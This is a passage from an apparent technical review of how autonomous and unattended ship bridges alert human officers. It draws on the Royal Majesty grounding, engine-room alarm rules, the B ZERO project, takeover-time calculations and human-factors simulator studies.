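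The harm from the loose threshold depends on how many calls reach one person. A ship with 20 encounters a day would take almost 14 years to reach 100,000. Its officer would get a call every four or five days, which seems bearable. An operator ashore on call for 20 such ships would get more than four calls a day, nearly all of them false, and might well begin to answer more slowly.

Better navigation makes the ship safer but gives its officer even more reason to ignore calls. If the system improved so much that only 1 encounter in 10,000 became an emergency, and the detector stayed the same, only about 1 call in 100 would be for a real emergency.

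The threshold for calling a human matters more in full-automation mode than in supervised mode, because the human gets no routine messages that might reveal an emergency the system missed. Full-automation mode therefore needs a looser threshold, so that the system calls more readily, but this brings back some of the interruptions that owners hope to get rid of.

In these calculations, all emergencies are equally easy to detect. In practice, a detector's misses are likely to cluster in situations its designers didn't foresee, and changing the threshold won't help if the system doesn't register anything unusual.

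### Hazards that the system has not learned

Some hazards depend on what an object means. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a flag that shows there are divers in the water and a vessel on fire. Conventional collision-avoidance software works from the positions and movements of objects, so it might steer around the boat with the flag and over the divers. It would not call a human, because it would not have detected an emergency.

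The proposed remedy is to look for unfamiliar scenes as well as known dangers. A fast monitor compares camera images with the vessel's earlier experience and alerts the operator if they differ greatly. A vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together, then chooses either to hold position or to take a cautious path from a set that other software has already checked for open water. The vessel carries out that choice until the operator takes over, which they can do at any moment.

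The researchers tested the choice of manoeuvre on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in less than ten seconds were almost as good at scene understanding as slower ones, and in scenes with a fire the system kept the vessel further away than methods based on geometry alone. A run on the water showed that the whole sequence, from alert to human control, could work. A sleeping officer would depend on the monitor that raises the alert, but the evidence for it is thinner because the researchers tested it on only a few cases.

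A monitor of this kind also raises false alarms, because many unfamiliar things are harmless, such as a regatta or a barge carrying a fairground ride. The manoeuvre makes these mistakes less harmful, since the vessel can pause safely while somebody looks at the picture. Christensen and colleagues designed it around a draft of the MASS Code, but the adopted text still has the provisions on detecting the limits of the design domain, entering a fallback state and notifying people.

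### The Royal Majesty

A system can also fail to detect an emergency because it has the wrong position for the ship. On 10 June 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), explains how several alarms failed to reveal the error for more than 34 hours.

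The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which slowly pushed the ship to the west.

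The receiver did detect the loss of its satellite signal, and it produced four indications of the change:

- It gave a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, lasting one second in total.
- It showed the abbreviations "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite position, on a display about the size of a playing card.
- It marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software was not programmed to recognise that marking.
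- It closed a switch that could have operated an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot had a further safeguard that should have caught the error. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions were almost identical, so the alarm did not sound as both drifted from the ship's true position. The ship's depth alarm was set at zero, the setting the crew normally used in port. The NTSB estimated that the usual setting of three metres might have warned the officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

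In the terms used earlier, the ship reported the failure for one second, and then the information was available on the small display for a day and a half. It was also recorded in a log on the bridge, which kept printing courses and a speed that didn't match the ship's actual movement. None of this reached the officers in a form that made them act.

The Royal Majesty was not an autonomous ship, and its officers were on watch throughout. They could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a land-based radio system that gave the correct position where the ship grounded. Lookouts also reported lights that should not have been visible from the planned route, but the second officer did not act on the reports. He also told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its probable cause, along with poor training and deficiencies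 in the design and use of the bridge system.

Neither mode would have prevented the accident by itself. In supervised mode, the system would have reported small corrections that seemed to keep the ship on its route, but each message would have been wrong by a greater distance than the last. In full-automation mode, it would have detected no emergency and sent no messages. In either mode, a supervisor who checked the depth or the second radio system would have had a chance to prevent the accident.

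Current standards would deal with part of the problem. Under the bridge standard, an alarm should keep sounding until somebody acknowledges it or the fault is gone, so a one-second chirp would not qualify. The MASS Code's list of alerts would cover the failure of an important position sensor. But an alarm that compares two positions is useful only if they come from independent sources. The Code expressly calls for fire to be detected and confirmed by independent means, but its navigation chapter has no equivalent provision for the ship's position. IMO's separate standards for integrated navigation systems do provide for checks on data quality.

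### When the call cannot get through

An alarm can usually reach an officer on board through the ship's own wiring, but it needs a radio or satellite link to reach an operator ashore, and that link may fail in the same storm that causes the emergency.

Several provisions of IMO's MASS Code are meant to prevent this. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. The owner should rank the data in advance so that the most important gets through if capacity falls. A sensible ranking would put a collision alarm ahead of live video. Remote operators should be able to see the state of the link. The ship should have measures ready in case the link deteriorates or fails, "including entering a fallback state when necessary".

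A ship that has lost its link can't notify anyone ashore that it has entered a fallback state. One solution is for the ship to send a short signal every few seconds and for equipment ashore to raise an alarm when the signal stops. This works even if the ship has lost all power. The alarm also needs a threshold for how long the signal must be missing. Nesting seagulls interrupted the data from Reach Remote 1, and an alarm with a very short threshold would have called the operators at every interruption.

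If a supervised ship with nobody aboard loses its link, it loses its supervisor at once, because no reports arrive and nobody can override the system. An uncrewed ship in full-automation mode might carry on exactly as before, since it wasn't reporting its decisions anyway, so the loss is easy to underrate. But the ship's ability to call for help is what justifies leaving it unsupervised, and it loses that ability along with the link.

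The owner could therefore make a working link part of the operational envelope, so that losing it always puts the ship into a fallback state. The Code already includes coverage and connectivity in the envelope. But a ship that stopped whenever its satellite signal dropped might block a traffic lane that it could have left safely in ten minutes. A graduated response seems better. The ship would continue briefly if the way ahead was clear, then slow down, then go to a place where it could wait. Each step has to work without instructions from shore, and the Code accordingly requires the machinery to tolerate a lost connection.

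A failure at the remote operations centre can cut off many ships at once. Under the Code, such a failure should not leave any ship in an unsafe state, and abnormal situations affecting more than one ship should rank as alarms. Workstations that show alerts for several ships should also be able to transfer the alerts for chosen ships to another workstation. This helps when one operator is overloaded, but if the whole centre loses its connection, the owner needs a second centre or people on board.

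If an intruder has compromised the centre's security, the ship should deliberately break the connection. The Code calls for a separate mechanism to shut down communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state until a secure centre can reach it, unless somebody can take control from another location, possibly aboard the ship. If the owner has only one centre and no crew aboard, the system would have nobody to call.

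## What can be learned from engine rooms that already run unattended?

Waking a bridge officer only when something goes wrong would be new, but engine rooms already work this way. On many cargo ships, the engineers go to bed at night and leave the machinery running with nobody near it. The rules call such an engine room a periodically unattended machinery space. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, a study of how long officers need to take control, compares it with a bridge whose crew act only when the system prompts them. In both cases, the person on duty can be resting when called.

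### What the system monitors and what it stops

The binding rules for unattended engine rooms are in part E of chapter II-1 of SOLAS. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) had already set out much of the arrangement. It counts a space as unattended when the watchkeeper has been moved to a place where he can't directly see, smell, touch or hear trouble starting, and automatic equipment compensates for his absence. An engineer reading gauges in a control room next to the engines is therefore normally in charge of an unattended space. By the same test, a bridge would be unattended if its only watchkeeper were ashore, even if she followed her screens closely.

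On a diesel engine, the system monitors lubricating oil pressure and the temperatures of the cooling water and exhaust gas, and checks the crankcase for oil mist, which can explode. It also monitors boiler water, fuel tanks, the electrical supply and water collecting in the bilges. Fire detectors cover the whole engine room, and their alarm has to look and sound different from all the others.

Any fault that needs attention raises an alarm, and the system also responds to some faults automatically. If the only running generator fails, a standby generator starts and connects itself. If the engine loses its lubricating oil or the water in a boiler runs low, the system shuts down that part of the plant.

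The 1971 recommendation also gives the engineers time to respond. The wells that collect bilge water should generally hold more than the normal drainage from the longest unattended period, and the controls for sea valves should be where somebody can reach them in time if water floods in. Rødseth and colleagues later set much the same condition for navigation, that the system must be able to cope for longer than the human needs to respond. A shipyard can meet this condition in the engine room by fitting a larger well, but on the bridge the time available depends on the open water around the ship, which other ships can reduce.

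### If nobody answers

Under SOLAS regulation II-1/51, the alarm sounds in the machinery control room and is connected to the engineers' public rooms and cabins. A selector switch directs it to the duty engineer's cabin, and at least one cabin must always be connected. If nobody attends to the alarm at the machinery within "a limited time" (the regulation gives no figure), the system sets off a second alarm for the engineers in general. In the UK, *Boilers and Machinery* (2004) requires this second alarm to be clearly audible in the engineers' accommodation.

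New Zealand's *Maritime Safety Regulations* (NZ Gazette, 1989) separate accepting an alarm from fixing the fault. The alarm sounds until somebody accepts it, but the visual indication stays on until the fault is gone, even if the engineer silences the alarm and falls asleep again.

The officer on the bridge is a further safeguard. IMO recommends that a system relaying a machinery alarm to the bridge also show the officer when somebody has accepted the alarm and is dealing with the fault. If it doesn't show this, the officer can call the engineers' accommodation on an independent line. If the bridge were unattended as well, both alarms would go to people in their cabins, and nobody awake would notice that an engineer hadn't answered.

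The alarm system can also fail. A table of SOLAS alarms published by PUC Overheid, a Dutch government site, includes an audible and visual alarm for the loss of the alarm system's normal power supply. Under the 1971 recommendation, a ship should also carry enough people to return to manned operation if essential alarms or controls stop working properly. An owner who employed fewer deck officers because the bridge could run unattended might find it hard to meet an equivalent rule for bridges.

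### Half a century of use

In Marine Link's *Thought Leadership* (2018), Matthieu de Tugny, then chief operating officer at Bureau Veritas, said the society developed its first notations for unmanned machinery spaces in the 1970s. The first problem, he said, was with the trade unions, because the notations took people out of those spaces. He didn't say whether the unions were more worried about jobs or safety, or how the dispute ended. Amendments to SOLAS made requirements for unattended machinery spaces binding in international shipping from 1 September 1984.

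Under IMO's 1971 recommendation, a ship's essential equipment should prove reliable during an initial period of operation before the flag state agrees that the engine room can be left unattended. Japan's two-stage inspection of autonomous ships follows the same principle.

Decades of use show that unattended engine rooms are workable, but not that they are as safe as engine rooms with an engineer on watch. Showing that would take a comparison of accident rates on otherwise similar ships. General accident statistics are little help. *Review of Autonomous and Remotely Controlled Ships in Maritime Sector* (Bratić, Pavić and colleagues, 2019) cites EMSA figures that attribute 62% of 880 accidental events to human error and 22% to equipment failure, but these figures don't separate attended engine rooms from unattended ones.

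They also describe a 2017 study of how 100 accidents might have gone if the ships had been unmanned. Collisions and groundings might have been much less likely, but some other accidents, such as fires, might have had worse consequences. An unattended engine room probably involves a milder version of this trade-off, since a fire there won't immediately hurt anyone, but nobody is there to put it out. An IMO subcommittee was still discussing the danger to engineers from engine-room fires in January 2026, Riviera reports.

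### An alarm that checks the officer

The bridge already has an alarm that checks whether the human is still responding, rather than telling the human about a fault in the machine. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) describes a timer that the officer on watch has to keep resetting. If the officer collapses or pirates take the bridge, the resets stop and the system calls for help in stages. The master sets the first interval, from 3 to 12 minutes.

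| Stage | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who can help | 5 min | 14 min |

On larger ships, the last stage can come up to a minute and a half later, to give the master time to reach the bridge. On non-passenger ships, the alarm may sound for everyone at once. At the longest setting, the two ships in the head-on meeting would come five nautical miles closer between the officer's last reset and the master's alarm.

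IMO tried to make the alarm hard to cheat. Holding the button down doesn't extend the interval, the crew should not be able to tamper with the equipment, and only the master can change the settings. But a single press resets it, so the alarm can confirm that somebody is awake on the bridge but not that they have looked out of the window. EVS's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft of the standard for testing these alarms, still incorporates the 2002 requirements.

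An officer who supervises an autonomous ship from the bridge could use this alarm unchanged. It doesn't suit an empty bridge, because in automatic mode it starts whenever the autopilot is engaged, and the crew can reset it only from the bridge. If the officers were below, it would wake the master within 13 minutes. The master would have to switch it off, and the ship would then need another way to confirm that the person on call could respond. As a small precedent, IMO recommended in 1971 that an engineer alone in the machinery space should have a way to signal to an attended station that he is there and well.

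### Does the model suit a ship in traffic?

Part of the engine-room approach carries over to navigation. Wind, visibility, water depth and the predicted passing distance of another ship are all measurable, so a designer can set limits for them as engineers do for oil pressure. But these measurements can be harder to interpret. Low oil pressure is bad for an engine whatever other ships are doing, while a predicted passing distance of one mile may be harmless or dangerous depending on which way the other ship is about to turn, and no gauge measures what its officer intends.

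Stopping is also harder, because shutting down an engine usually protects the engine but may leave the ship drifting towards rocks or into the path of a tanker. In its engine-room rules, IMO therefore recommends that the bridge be able to override an automatic engine stop in an emergency, since losing the engine can be better than losing the ship. If the remote control of the engine fails, the propeller should keep its set speed and direction until somebody takes over locally. Both provisions rely on a person who can see what is around the ship. On an unattended bridge, the system would have to judge the situation itself or wake somebody to do so.

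These differences are a reason to leave the bridge unattended only in certain places and for limited periods. Bratić and colleagues define this "periodically unmanned bridge" as one where the ship runs with nobody on the bridge for a time, for example in good weather on the open sea, while the crew stay on board and come if called. They also reproduce a scale by the consultancy Ramboll that puts such a bridge in its lowest, "manual" category, provided an officer is on standby and the ship has enough technical support and warning systems, although Bureau Veritas would probably call the same arrangement full automation.

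*Towards a Vision of Bridge Zero* (Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Finnish workshop that asked 11 people from industry and research what an unattended bridge would need. They generally agreed that the main reason to build one was safety, and that the system must recognise its own limits early enough to call the crew. They also feared a system that made judgements without giving the crew useful information, so that nobody knew who was in control. They raised arguments on both sides about whether a shortage of seafarers made the idea urgent, since owners can still hire skilled crews in countries where wages are lower.

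### B ZERO's eight-hour watch

The German project B ZERO tried to build a ship's bridge that could stay empty for up to eight hours. The research centre Fraunhofer CML led the project, with partners including the shipowner Schulte Group, the equipment maker Wärtsilä SAM and Germany's maritime agency. According to Fraunhofer CML's *Project Description*, the government contributed €2.7 million for work from December 2019 to November 2022.

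The team's preliminary limits, in *Learning to Swim*, look much like an engine-room alarm list. Some require the officer to take over the watch. Others require her only to come to the bridge and evaluate the situation, after which she may leave the system in charge. The main ones are:

| Condition | Limit | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Force 8 (a gale) or more | Take over |
| Water under the keel | 50 metres or less | Take over |
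| Area marked as unsuitable for autonomy | 12 minutes away or less | Take over |
| Arrival at the next waypoint | 15 minutes or more off schedule | Take over |
| Radar, GPS, steering gear or any of nine other systems | Failure | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluate |
| Another ship, if own ship must give way | Will pass within 1.5 miles in 12 minutes or less | Evaluate |
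| Another ship, if it must give way | Will pass within 1.5 miles in 15 minutes or less | Evaluate |

Few of these are emergencies. Oddly, the officer must take over when the ship is running 15 minutes late, but need only evaluate a possible collision. This may be partly because the system can offer her a choice of manoeuvres to avoid the other ship. While the system waits for her to choose, the ship is back at Bureau Veritas's A2, where the system proposes an action and a human confirms it.

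The limits also keep the system away from coasts. A ship that draws ten metres would need more than 60 metres of water, which rules out most of the southern North Sea. The master could adjust many of the limits to suit the ship. Heavy traffic would also require a takeover, but the team had not yet defined "heavy traffic".

In the head-on meeting described earlier, the system turned ten minutes before the two ships would have met. B ZERO's 12-minute limit would have brought the officer to the bridge before that, so the system would have to turn sooner to let her sleep. A 30-degree turn at six miles would clear the other ship by about 1.5 miles, right at the limit, even if that ship held its course. Early, large manoeuvres are therefore more likely to stay within the limits. They are good seamanship but need sea room.

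In *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz planned two kinds of handover. For an expected one, such as the approach to shallow water, they adapted the ordinary change of watch. The officer waits for any manoeuvre to finish, reads the master's orders, studies the traffic and then takes control. For an unexpected handover, they started from what happens when an officer summons the master. The officer takes control early and leaves the paperwork for later, and the system shows her the dangerous ship, the room available and a recommended manoeuvre.

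The researchers had not settled how a computer would judge whether an officer is fit to take over, as the officer going off duty does at an ordinary change of watch. Their plans also rested on interviews with only four experienced officers, because the pandemic kept them from observing handovers on board or in a simulator. They worried that officers would lose skills they no longer used once the system did the work, and suggested that the expected handovers could serve as regular practice.

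The partners described the officer's role differently. Hochgeschurz and colleagues wrote that the officer was not responsible for supervising the system while it stayed within its limits, and expected this to avoid the boredom and fatigue of supervision. Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement's *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO* gives bridge officers "a monitoring role" alongside other work, which would rule out sleeping.

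The partners presented their results in September 2023. Fraunhofer CML's *News 3.23* (2023) reports that they installed the navigation system on a ship, added cameras and short-range radars, and tested everything in real runs. The system alerted an officer when a situation was unclear. The newsletter calls the project a success but doesn't report how long the bridge stayed empty, how often the system alerted the officer or whether it missed anything. This account is evidence that the partners built a working system, but not that an officer could count on eight undisturbed hours.

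Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement says the system is designed for the open sea, where there is less traffic, and needs much more training data before it can handle other situations. The company hopes to extend it gradually to busier waters, because crews most need the relief there.

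## Can someone called only in an emergency take over in time?

An officer on call can take over in time if the system alerts them early enough, but usually not if it waits until the situation already looks like an emergency. An officer who has to get up, reach the bridge and understand what is happening needs several minutes, and two ships meeting head-on have few minutes to avoid a collision. The MASS Code calls for "ample time" but gives no figure, so each owner has to determine one.

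### How much time a turn leaves

A takeover succeeds only if

*A* > *T* + *S*

*A* is the time available, from the alert until the ship must be on a new course to pass safely. *T* is the takeover time, which a person needs to understand the situation and give the right order. *S* is the ship's response time, from the order until the ship is on its new course.

The two ships in the earlier example are closing at 24 knots, so an alert gives the officer 15 minutes before contact if it comes at 6 nautical miles, 7.5 minutes at 3 miles, and 2.5 minutes at 1 mile. The officer can't use all of that time, because a turn needs distance to take effect. If both ships have the same speed and only one of them turns, by an angle *θ* at a distance *d*, they pass *d* × sin(*θ*/2) apart. To pass half a mile clear, the turning ship has to be on its new course while the ships are still about 2 miles apart if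 it turns 30 degrees, or 1 mile apart if it turns 60.

Suppose the ship turns at 30 degrees a minute, so that *S* is one minute for the smaller turn and two for the larger:

| Distance at the alert | Time to contact | Time left for the person, 30-degree turn | Time left for the person, 60-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 15 min | 9 min | 10.5 min |
| 3 miles | 7.5 min | 1.5 min | 3 min |
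| 2 miles | 5 min | None | 0.5 min |
| 1 mile | 2.5 min | None | None |

These figures are slightly pessimistic, because a ship starts moving sideways before it finishes turning. At one mile a hard turn might still avoid contact, but with less than half a mile to spare. In the table, halving the distance at the alert from 6 miles to 3 halves the time to contact, but it cuts the time left for the officer by more than two-thirds for the larger turn and by five-sixths for the smaller one.

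Stopping is a poor substitute for turning here. If the ship can stop within one mile by slowing steadily from 12 knots, stopping takes ten minutes, while the other ship covers two miles. If the officer had ordered the stop when the ships were 3 miles apart, the other ship would arrive just as hers stopped in its path.

### How long masters say they need

The best evidence about people called to a ship's bridge comes from masters' memories. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* treats an ordinary ship as autonomous from the master's point of view, because it runs without the master until an officer calls. The researchers surveyed 47 qualified masters, 38 of whom had answered emergency calls and averaged about 11 each over their careers.

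The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. After an alert at 3 miles, the average master would be in time for the 60-degree turn, with about six seconds to spare, but too late for the 30-degree turn. Nine of the 47 masters estimated five minutes for an emergency, which is too slow for either turn at that distance. Eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 miles in five minutes. The longest emergency estimate was 10 minutes, too long for the 30-degree turn even after an alert at 6 miles.

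The masters surveyed also reported that they needed an average of 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency and had 10.3. In their most stressful one, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. These averages don't show whether every master had enough time. A master who needed ten minutes but had only eight would have been too late. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for a stressful call. Masters had presumably dealt with many such encounters before, so the researchers suspect that officers often called too late.

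The study concludes that masters respond in about the same time however urgent the call is. That fits the two sets of remembered emergencies, but not the masters' general estimates, in which a routine response takes twice as long as an emergency one. A master who doesn't know how urgent a call is may have to assume it's an emergency. An alert that stated the time left would let the master judge the urgency.

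Three minutes is probably optimistic for full-automation mode. The masters were recalling events from memory, and the survey didn't separate those who had been asleep from those who were awake. They also had an officer on the bridge who had been watching the traffic and could explain it, while an officer who arrives on an empty bridge has only the alarms and messages. Of 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective, and 11 rated them as ineffective.

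Rødseth and colleagues' rough figure of 20 minutes for a sleeping crew is much longer, partly because it is meant as an upper limit, not an average. An owner who wants to let officers sleep should plan for closer to 20 minutes unless drills on that ship, ideally unannounced and in the middle of the night, support a shorter time.

Inland vessels have less room. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), of the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, wrote *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* for the Dutch waterways authority. They examined what happens when a remotely steered barge loses its data link while nobody is in the wheelhouse, and assumed that a boatmaster needs at least three minutes to get there, grasp the situation and gain control. At 8 knots, a barge would cover 0.4 nautical miles in three minutes, and many waterways have a bend, bridge or lock within that distance.

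They conclude that the vessel must be able to hold a safe position or track by itself for as long as the boatmaster needs. If it can't, a competent person has to stay in the wheelhouse. An autopilot that only follows a planned track doesn't qualify, because it can't detect and avoid other vessels. The three-minute figure is an assumption, so its agreement with the masters' average isn't independent confirmation.

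For a planned handover, Schipper and Hijdra advise the crew to set the engines to zero and the rudder close to straight, on a stretch with no bends, bridges, locks or other traffic, and with an extra lookout present. In an emergency, none of this may be possible, and the person taking over may concentrate so hard on regaining control that they neglect the navigation. Schipper and Hijdra therefore want a second person to come and help.

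A remote operator who is already at the desk doesn't have to walk to the controls. Earlier studies cited in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* suggest a takeover time of about 20 seconds or more for someone in the control room. In 20 seconds, the two ships in the example would come 0.13 miles closer. Takeover is faster still in cars, where *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a research review, found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when another task had occupied them, especially a demanding one. But drivers are already in their seats with the road in front of them, so these results are of little use for an officer in a cabin.

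### Response deadlines in ship approval

Rødseth and colleagues turn the comparison into a condition for approving a ship. The response deadline, for which the automation can keep operating safely, must be longer than the operator's maximum response time. The two times also determine how they classify automation:

| Degree of automation | Response deadline | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
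| Low | Zero | Stay at the controls |
| Partial | More than zero, but the system can't calculate it | Leave briefly, on their own judgement |
| Constrained | The system can calculate it | Leave, and rely on the system to call in time |
| Full | Unlimited | Leave for good |

An officer could sleep under constrained automation, but not under partial automation. A partially automated system might cope for an hour, but it can't predict how long it will cope, so someone has to keep judging whether it is safe to be away. Full-automation mode therefore needs a system that can predict its own limits as well as steer.

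Each function has its own deadline for human takeover, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If the navigation system can run without human help for 25 minutes but the power supply for only 10, a crew who need 20 minutes to respond can't take over in time, even if there are no other ships nearby.

The paper's controller prompts the operator to intervene when traffic becomes too dense, but continues to steer in the meantime. If the operator has not taken control by the deadline, the controller puts the ship into a minimum risk condition, such as stopping and holding position, so a late response should not lead to a collision. This condition corresponds to the MASS Code's fallback state.

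The deadline for a person to take over must be the last moment when an order to turn would still leave the ship enough room. It must be earlier if the fallback also needs room, for instance because the ship must turn away before it can safely stop. If a designer set the deadline at the moment of contact, a person could meet it and still be too late to save the ship.

Rødseth and colleagues argue that response times give a clearer criterion for approval than levels based on which stages of a task the machine performs. Their case is good because a flag state can measure a response time in a drill, while the label "supervised" doesn't specify how far the supervisor is from the controls. The deadline for taking over is harder to establish because, as they note, it is generally impossible to know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation. A calculated deadline of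 20 minutes may shrink to five if the other ship turns the wrong way.

One answer is to allow more time between the alert and the deadline, which increases *A* in the inequality. The cautious manoeuvre that Christensen and colleagues tested on harbour scenes is meant to do this. Reducing *T* by making people faster is more difficult.

### Why people outside the loop respond slowly or wrongly

A person steering a ship repeatedly watches it, decides, acts and sees the result. Human-factors researchers call this cycle the control loop, and someone who only supervises, or who is asleep, is outside it. According to the researcher Mica Endsley, people outside the loop are slow to realise that they need to intervene, and perform worse when they do.

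Endsley attributes this to a loss of situation awareness, which she divides into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the head-on meeting, the officer who has just reached the bridge perceives an echo on the radar. She then has to understand that the echo is a ship that has turned to port when it should have turned to starboard, and project where both ships will be in three minutes and whether her own turn would take her clear or make things worse. She can perceive the echo at a glance, but to understand and project its movement she may have to watch it for a while, because its present position alone doesn't show how it got there.

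She may respond quickly but wrongly if she acts before reaching the third level, and waiting until she is certain may leave the ship too little room to maneuver.

People who are supposed to be watching have a different difficulty. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis written at MARIN, reviews several of the classic experiments:

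- Mackworth (1950) asked people to watch a clock and note whenever its hand skipped a second. Their performance fell sharply after 30 minutes.
- May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that the more reliable the automation was, the worse people were at detecting its failures.
- Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid and trained them not to trust it completely. They still followed it into errors, and did worse overall than people without the aid.
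- Pazouki and colleagues (2018) ran a maritime test with 12 participants. Among those without specific training, all but one missed an automation failure that no alarm announced.

The last of these studies is the closest to a ship's bridge and also the smallest. Its result resembles what happened on the Royal Majesty, whose officers relied on a wrong position for more than a day.

These findings mostly concern supervised mode, since an officer asleep in her cabin can't become a careless monitor. When she is called, she has no picture of the situation, whereas a supervisor may have an outdated one. She at least knows that she has none, which gives her a reason to look at everything afresh. But with two or three minutes left, she may have little choice but to accept whatever manoeuvre the system recommends, and then her presence adds little protection against the system's mistakes.

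Remote operators also lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on technology, as Lynch notes in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Southampton. For example, an officer on the bridge feels the ship heel as it turns, while an operator ashore has to find the rate of turn on a screen.

### What happened in the simulators

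Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on takeovers from shore. Their 32 participants, some of them navigators and some video gamers, monitored simulated vessels and then had to intervene. The researchers varied five things:

| Factor | Conditions compared | Result |
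|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with less time |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

Each participant intervened twice. In one case the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, as it would in full-automation mode. In the other the participant had to notice the event and take over, as a supervisor might. Comparing the two would be useful here, but everyone did them in the same order, so practice could account for any difference.

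The minor effect of monitoring time is mildly encouraging, but half an hour is short compared with the usual four-hour watch at sea, and Mackworth's volunteers only began to do badly after about 30 minutes. The time limits may also partly explain the finding on gamers. With 20 or 60 seconds to act, quick handling of a screen matters a lot, and navigators have little time to use their knowledge of how encounters develop. The result on available time is the best supported of the five, since it agrees with the survey, the research on cars and common sense.

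A faster response isn't always better. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency*, simulated a sudden transfer of control to students, officers and captains. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, so participants couldn't assess the traffic beforehand. Among those who avoided a collision, students and officers responded relatively early. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they acted to gain time and distance. The captains responded later, after gathering enough information.

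Both approaches worked for those people, which makes *T* harder to define. If *T* ends when the person first moves the controls, the students were faster than the captains. If it ends when the person understands the situation, the students may have acted before their takeover ended, and that action may have lengthened *A*, as a cautious manoeuvre by the system would. A designer could therefore train officers to make a safe holding move first and investigate afterwards, provided the ship has room to manoeuvre.

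Japan's MEGURI2040 programme built a simulator of a remote operations centre to find out which skills operators would need. *Monitoring of One Vessel* (Kato, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 qualified deck officers took part in pairs. In the staffing model behind the experiment, one operator watches and reports, and a more senior one decides when to manoeuvre. The system raised an alert if another ship would come too close within 12 minutes. "Too close" meant within 0.7 nautical miles or 6.4 ship's lengths ahead, and within 0.2 miles or 1.4 lengths on the other sides.

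In the head-on meeting, the two ships close 4.8 miles in 12 minutes. Those 12 minutes leave the person six minutes for the smaller turn or seven and a half for the larger. That is enough for the average master in the survey but far too little for a crew who need 20 minutes. The set-up also included a 30-second communication delay between ship and shore, during which the ships would close another 0.2 miles.

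Kato asked participants which skills mattered but did not measure how quickly they took over. They rated every proposed skill as necessary and stressed experience at sea. For the senior role, participants with at least five years at sea tended to combine reports from the crew and the other operator with their own knowledge of the ship. The scenario assumed daylight, at least ten miles of visibility, light winds and a qualified person on board, so taking over in fog with nobody aboard would be harder.

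None of these experiments tested the case that full-automation mode depends on most, in which an officer is woken from sleep and must act within minutes. The evidence for that case comes from the masters' survey and rough estimates.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Researchers outside shipping have long debated whether automation that helps in routine operation makes people worse at coping when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness and worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

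If this holds at sea, an owner who judges a system by its uneventful voyages will see only the benefits. But the finding doesn't help much in choosing between the two modes, because the system selects the actions in both.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged this finding. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear power plant control room and did not find the trade-off. Many of the earlier experiments had used simple laboratory tasks and participants with little training. Professionals who know their plant, work as a team and have procedures for failures may compensate for what they lose through automation. Wickens, Onnasch and their colleagues replied that the nuclear study was not a proper test of the effect.

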